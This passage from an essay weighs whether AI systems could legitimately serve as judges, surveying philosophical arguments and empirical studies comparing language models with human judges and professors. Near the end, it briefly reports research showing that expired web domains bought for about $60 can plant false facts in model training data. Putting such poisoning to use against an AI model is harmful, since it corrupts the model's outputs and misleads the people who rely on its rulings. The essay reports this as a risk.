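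Volokh could reply that a blind contest, a constitutional amendment and years of trial in arbitration together also form a process that people can defend in advance. The choice then depends on what reasoned decisions are worth compared with cheap and quick ones, which Afrouzi himself calls the hard question. He adds that courts are slow largely because governments choose to underfund them. In *Algorithms and adjudication* (2023), Lucy accuses the enthusiasts of trying to replace adjudication as we know it and calls their proposal "game-ending". Lucy is mainly attacking people who think that law can be certain and determinate, which Volokh doesn't claim. But Volokh is willing to amend the Constitution for AI judges, so he might well accept Lucy's description of the proposal.

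Juries are a problem for Afrouzi because they send people to prison without giving reasons, and each juror may have had a different reason. He admits that this objection is powerful and that he may have to limit his argument to trials without a jury.

### Whether AI only correlates

Afrouzi's argument also depends on the premise that every relevant AI, present or future, reasons only by correlation. His example is software that flags hate speech. He says such a program predicts which posts a human moderator would flag, rather than judging the posts itself, and engineers improve it by finding better predictors. He cites research by Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues, who compared programs trained on people's judgments of whether a post broke a rule with programs trained on their judgments of only whether it had the feature the rule forbids. The first group predicted people's verdicts better,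 because people are less likely to say that a post breaks the rule than that it has the feature. Afrouzi thinks the better programs are still only predicting, and that an AI judge could never do anything else.

This argument has two difficulties. First, Afrouzi sets the standard for human judges very low. A judge who applies a rule mechanically meets it, because "there is a rule" is at least the right kind of reason. Volokh's Judge Hal seems to meet it too, since Hal would rule against Tom because of a rule about debts. Hal also has some basis in real systems, since Crootof, drawing on the law professor Harry Surden, reports that most AI systems in 2019 combined learned patterns with rules that people had written. Afrouzi limits his argument to data-driven systems, which may exclude Hal, but then he hasn't shown that no AI could meet his standard.

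The second difficulty is that how a machine learned doesn't settle what it does now. Developers first train a language model to predict text. They often then reward it for answers that pass a check, such as a proof that holds or a program that runs, whether or not a person would have written them. Afrouzi could say that the result is still only statistics. But a human brain is only cells firing, and he still accepts that human judges have reasons. He says that they reason at a higher level than the cells, and that an algorithm's statistics are already its higher level, with nothing above them.

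That last step needs an argument, especially since he allows that machines might be conscious and might fully understand what they write, and doesn't deny that they can reason morally. It is plausible that the hate-speech filter bases its decisions on a correlation, but it is hard to see why the same must be true of a machine that understands a rule and works out what it requires.

JR-R may well be such a machine. Afrouzi says he is not discussing the artificial general intelligence "from science fiction that has a mind of its own". He thinks an artificial judge whose decisions really rested on reasons would be as fictional as a magical creature. JR-R is that kind of fictional judge, or at least the story allows it to be. So Afrouzi defends Kerr and Mathen's intuition only for machines quite unlike JR-R.

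### Judges who could be defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, also expect machines to outperform human experts and look for an objection to AI judges that would still hold if they did. They propose that in a democracy, those who judge should also be subject to judgment. A juror who convicts a neighbor could one day be on trial, and the neighbor could have been on the jury. Each can therefore see the verdict as something citizens impose on themselves. Frank Pasquale, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, quotes its claim that this reversibility has "intrinsic value" even if it makes decisions no more accurate. He adds that a robot could not experience punishment as a human does, and that any remorse it showed in jail would be a simulation.

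Like Kerr and Mathen's community argument, the role-reversal argument concerns the judge's relation to the people she judges, whatever her skill. But it requires something more definite, that she be answerable to the same law. Afrouzi rejects the community argument by pointing to colonial courts, whose judges did not belong to the communities they judged. Those courts show that an outsider can decide cases, but they are a poor model of legitimacy. Role reversal suggests one reason, which is that a colonial judge enforced laws he would hardly ever have to face himself.

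JR-R does fairly well by this standard, at least until the operation in London. The police could have arrested it, anyone could have sued it, and it sincerely believed that it could go to prison like everybody else. After the discovery, prosecutors might see it only as equipment belonging to US Robots, and equipment isn't put on trial. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Congress could make JR-R answerable to the law by passing a statute. If Pasquale is right, a statute would not be enough, because it could not make prison matter to a machine.

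In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role reversal is only a means to other ends, and that a system of AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. For example, if the purpose of role reversal is to stop judges from being careless with powers that others could one day use against them, an AI that was never careless wouldn't need it. This doesn't answer Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who think that role reversal is valuable in itself.

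In a sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connect role reversal with mercy, which they consider essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. Volokh would point out that a blind panel might find an AI's sentences more compassionate than a human's. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could agree and still deny that leniency counts as mercy when it comes from something that could never need mercy itself. But mercy matters most in sentencing, and a Chief Justice hardly ever sentences anyone, so their argument, if correct, is stronger against AI in criminal trial courts than against JR-R.

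### Balkin's canon of avoidance

Balkin took neither side on whether a robot can be a judge. "Like the real (non-robot) John Roberts, I demurred," he writes, and he says he argued for a canon of avoidance. The verb may be a lawyer's joke, since a demurrer accepts the other side's facts but denies that they are enough to win the case. The comparison may refer to the 2012 health insurance case, in which Roberts saved the requirement to buy insurance by reading the penalty for disobeying it as a tax. Balkin's post is a single paragraph and doesn't give his argument, so his case for avoidance has to be reconstructed.

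The de facto officer doctrine would already keep most of JR-R's past rulings valid, and JR-R might resign. Courts would then have to decide whether JR-R can be a judge only if it stayed on and someone with an open case objected to its sitting. If they waited for that case, they would at least have a real dispute to decide, and perhaps a better understanding of what such machines are.

However, only courts can avoid a question in this way. A legislature considering whether to let an AI decide small claims has no other ground to decide on. If it puts the question off, it in effect chooses to keep human judges for the time being, along with their costs and delays.

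## What experiments and court practice show

Kerr and Mathen stipulate that JR-R's opinions are as good as a human judge's. Researchers have begun to test whether real language models can match human judges.

### Can AI decide cases as well as people?

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Some versions of the case made the defendant more sympathetic than others, and some made the lower court's decision fit precedent better. The judges responded to how sympathetic the defendant was, while GPT-4o ignored this and responded strongly to precedent. Students in the earlier experiment had behaved like GPT-4o. Prompts meant to make the model decide more like a judge had little success.

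Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5 on a case in which a driver injures a friend in a car accident and the court must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while 61 federal judges did so only 52 percent of the time, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*. With two possible answers, chance alone would give 50 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. Newer models have since superseded all three.

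Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but they admit that this may be unfair to the judges. Some versions of the case called for a fixed rule and others for a flexible standard. A standard leaves judges some discretion, so those who gave the "wrong" answer under it may have had a good reason. However, the judges didn't do significantly better under the rule, where that excuse is much weaker.

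Posner doesn't conclude that AI would make the better judge. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out in an April 2026 lecture that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

Whether strictness counts for or against the machine depends partly on why the judges departed from the law. A judge who bends a rule to avoid a cruel result can say so in her opinion, and a higher court can check her reasoning. But in the war crimes experiment, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who ran the original study, found that the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but never the defendant's personal characteristics. Sympathy that a judge leaves out of her opinion looks more like bias than wisdom. If judges should act like umpires, as Roberts told the Senate, GPT-4o did the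 job better than the judges in the experiment.

These judges seem not to have decided for the reasons they gave, which is a problem for Afrouzi's objection that an AI's decision would not rest on its printed reasons. Posner shares Afrouzi's worry about AI, but he also thinks that courts' "official story" about their decisions differs from how they actually make them. Models learn law from the official story, which may be why they follow it so closely. Afrouzi can still say that human judges are at least able to decide for the reasons they give.

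*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) gives Kerr and Mathen better support. Katz and Zamir ran six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions in total, on cases where a legal rule conflicts with justice in the particular circumstances. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now superseded, with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced law and justice, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference.

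That balancing is plausibly part of the further work that Kerr and Mathen think judges do, and these models weren't doing it. But the failure shows in their decisions, so the expert panel in Volokh's output test could notice it and reject the program. Comparing decisions can't test Kerr and Mathen's harder claim, that something would be missing even from a machine whose decisions were as good as a judge's.

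Katz and Zamir also found that the models became somewhat less rigid when they had to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own. So for these models, deciding a case isn't quite the same as forecasting the judge's ruling. Afrouzi could answer that when the models decide a case, they are forecasting the text of a typical opinion.

Models can be rigid even about vague standards. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models from 2024 and 2025 to give a number for what is legally reasonable in 25 situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering for repairs. Each model answered each question 20 times, without giving reasons. The researchers also surveyed 500 people online, about half of whom gave the reasonable amount and the rest the ideal one.

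The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones. This counts against the idea that only someone who has lived in a community can pick up its norms, though it doesn't make the model a member. But the spread of answers differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models agreed with one another more than people did. For example, nearly all the models gave the landlord's tenant 24 hours. The models also leaned toward companies and the government. Their median answer was that a carmaker should spend 5 percent of its profits on additional safety features, while the human median was 15 percent. The median time the government can detain an immigrant in order to deport them was 90 days for the models and 10 for people.

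Patel and colleagues see signs of a pro-government bias, but some of the models' answers may simply reflect legal rules, while people relied on their own sense of what is reasonable. US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, and many states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. If so, the models' answers were decent legal research, but the models would make poor jurors, because courts rely on juries for their sense of what is reasonable. The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents.

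Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, ran a large bias test like the one Volokh suggests. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, made 177,100 versions of the facts by altering details that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's wealth or the judge's age, and had 16 models pass sentence. With the models' randomness set to its minimum, changing such a detail changed the sentence more than 15 percent of the time on average. Of the 15 models they ran at this setting, 14 showed more bias than chance would explain. Where the defendant's sex made a difference, women generally got lighter sentences, as earlier research had found in human decisions. On average, the models' sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years.

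No judges sentenced the altered cases, so the study doesn't show that the models were more biased than Chinese judges. Most of the models were also small or medium-sized and didn't reason step by step before answering, although Hu and colleagues found no sign that newer models were fairer. The models whose sentences were closest to the real ones tended to be more biased, which is the most troubling result for a supporter of AI judges. Developers who train a program to match past judgments may be training it to repeat past prejudice. Volokh's contest rewards persuasive opinions, but a persuasive opinion can hide the same prejudice, so he would need the separate bias test.

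Other researchers have run contests closer to Volokh's. In a Stanford study, Salinas et al. (2026) had 16 law professors and language models answer 40 questions about contract law. The professors then compared answers without knowing who had written them, and preferred the AI's answer in 75 percent of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). But they were choosing the best answer to give a student, which is easier than deciding which of two litigants should win.

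In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, and asked people and models to infer it from the rest of the document. The answers could then be checked against the original. Laypeople were right about half the time, practicing lawyers 59 percent of the time, and models 88 percent. When the parties had agreed on something unusual, the models' score fell to about 60 percent, which was still higher than that of any human group. Courts do similar work when a contract leaves something out, so Volokh can fairly cite this result in his favor. It has no bearing on cases where the judge must decide what the law should be, because those cases have no existing answer to check against.

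*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports much less favorable results. Language models attempted the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, and the examiners found "cardinal errors". GPT-4.1, since superseded by OpenAI, wrote rulings that could strike a non-expert as professional work. One comment was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". This supports Volokh's preference for expert evaluators, but it makes his willingness to accept a panel of politicians look risky.

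Volokh's other condition, that nobody can corrupt the program, also looks hard to meet. In Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges*, a panelist describes research by Google computer scientists who found that someone could buy expired web domains for as little as $60 and use them to plant a false fact in the data that developers train models on. A litigant with a large case at stake could easily afford that.

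### Do people accept AI judges as fair?

People are more willing to obey the law when they think that courts follow fair procedures, so an AI judge that decided well could still do harm if the public thought it unfair. In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked ordinary people to rate the fairness of imagined legal proceedings. Participants rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI. The difference shrank when the AI judge gave litigants a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. The researchers thought that such measures might even eliminate it. The experiments predate ChatGPT, so attitudes may have changed since.

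The real Roberts mentioned this fairness gap in his 2023 report on the federal courts, describing a persistent public view that human decisions, for all their flaws, are "fairer than whatever the machine spits out".

Perceived fairness differs from legitimacy. People accepted JR-R as a judge for years, yet Kerr and Mathen still doubt its legitimacy, so a survey showing that the public trusted AI judges would not remove their doubt. The fairness gap also doesn't refute Volokh, who can reply that people will come to trust AI judges after seeing them decide cases well.

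The experiments bear more directly on the community argument, to the extent that being a member of the community depends on being recognized as one. If people kept refusing to accept AI judges, that would support Kerr and Mathen. But the effect of a hearing and a clear explanation suggests that part of what people miss in an AI judge is the chance to speak and to understand the result, and a machine might be able to provide both.

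The results of the fairness experiments and the Stanford contest could both be right, because participants in the experiments knew which judge was a machine, while the Stanford professors didn't know which answers came from AI. The same people could admire an opinion and then trust it less once they learned that a machine wrote it. Americans would be in that position after JR-R's operation. An experimenter could test this by asking people to rate a judge's record, telling them that the judge was a machine, and asking them to rate the record again. A drop in the ratings wouldn't show which rating people ought to keep.

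### What do courts allow?

In 2024 the Canadian Judicial Council, a body of senior judges, issued guidelines on AI that now apply to Mathen. They allow judges to use AI but not to delegate decisions to it, just as judges may not delegate decisions to a law clerk. This is compatible with Kerr and Mathen's view that judging should remain human, and also with Volokh's plan, in which AI starts out as an assistant.

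Roberts's 2023 report is now mainly of historical interest, since it predates all the models in the experiments above. He predicted that human judges "will be around for a while" but that AI would significantly affect their work, especially in trial courts. He noted that many tennis tournaments have replaced line judges with cameras. He wrote that a ball is either in or out, whereas legal decisions often involve gray areas that need human judgment. This contrasts with his earlier comparison of judges with umpires.

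American judges differ on whether to allow AI in their chambers. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. About 62 percent of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 5.4 percent used one daily, according to Practice Source's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that a third permitted or encouraged AI in their chambers and 20 percent prohibited it. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so actual use could be lower.

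Some judges are open about using AI. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked AI models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and described the exercise in a separate opinion. He had at first thought using language models to interpret legal texts was "positively ludicrous", but had come around to "a pretty firm 'maybe.'"

A more extreme allegation, that a judge had left an entire ruling to AI, reached a federal court in 2026. The court held that the judge was immune from the lawsuit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*. US judges have long been immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even malicious ones, so that fear of lawsuits doesn't influence their decisions. Immunity therefore doesn't mean that judges may let AI decide cases. A party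 who loses because of an AI-written ruling normally has to appeal.

If the allegation is true, the case is almost the reverse of JR-R's. The judge was human and held the office, but a machine did the work. Kerr and Mathen's doubts about justification would still apply, because nobody would have reasoned from the law to the result, though their doubts about the oath would not. If they are right about what judging involves, a human judge must do more than sign the ruling.

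No court has clearly let AI decide cases alone. Datzov (2024), in *AI Jurisprudence*, writes that courts around the world have begun to adopt "automated adjudicators", but some well-known examples do not fit that description. Press reports in 2019 said that Estonia was building a robot judge for small claims, but its justice ministry later denied it. In July 2026, Abu Dhabi's courts announced an AI platform to support judicial decisions, planned to start in September. Life.ru's *Первый в мире судебный ИИ заработает в Абу-Даби в сентябре* (2026) calls it the world's first judicial AI, but it is to operate under strict human control.

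That control may mean less when a judge has many cases. Russia's courts want AI to draft 30 to 50 percent of their procedural documents by 2030, according to RuNews24.ru's *Искусственный интеллект изменит российское правосудие к 2030 году* (2026). A judge who only has time to skim and sign such drafts would still legally be the decision-maker, but she would do little of the work that Kerr and Mathen consider essential.

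Private arbitration has gone further, as Volokh expected. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, present Arbitrus, an AI system that decides commercial disputes itself. They say it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000, but they are selling the system. Much of Kerr and Mathen's case doesn't apply to arbitrators, who take no constitutional oath and need not speak for a community because their authority comes from the parties' agreement.

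But Gandall and colleagues also hope that mass private arbitration will gradually outcompete the public courts. Many of the people then bound by arbitration would be customers or employees who had accepted an arbitration clause without reading it. They would have legally consented to an AI judge, but hardly in any fuller sense, so their agreement would be a much weaker reason for them to accept its rulings.
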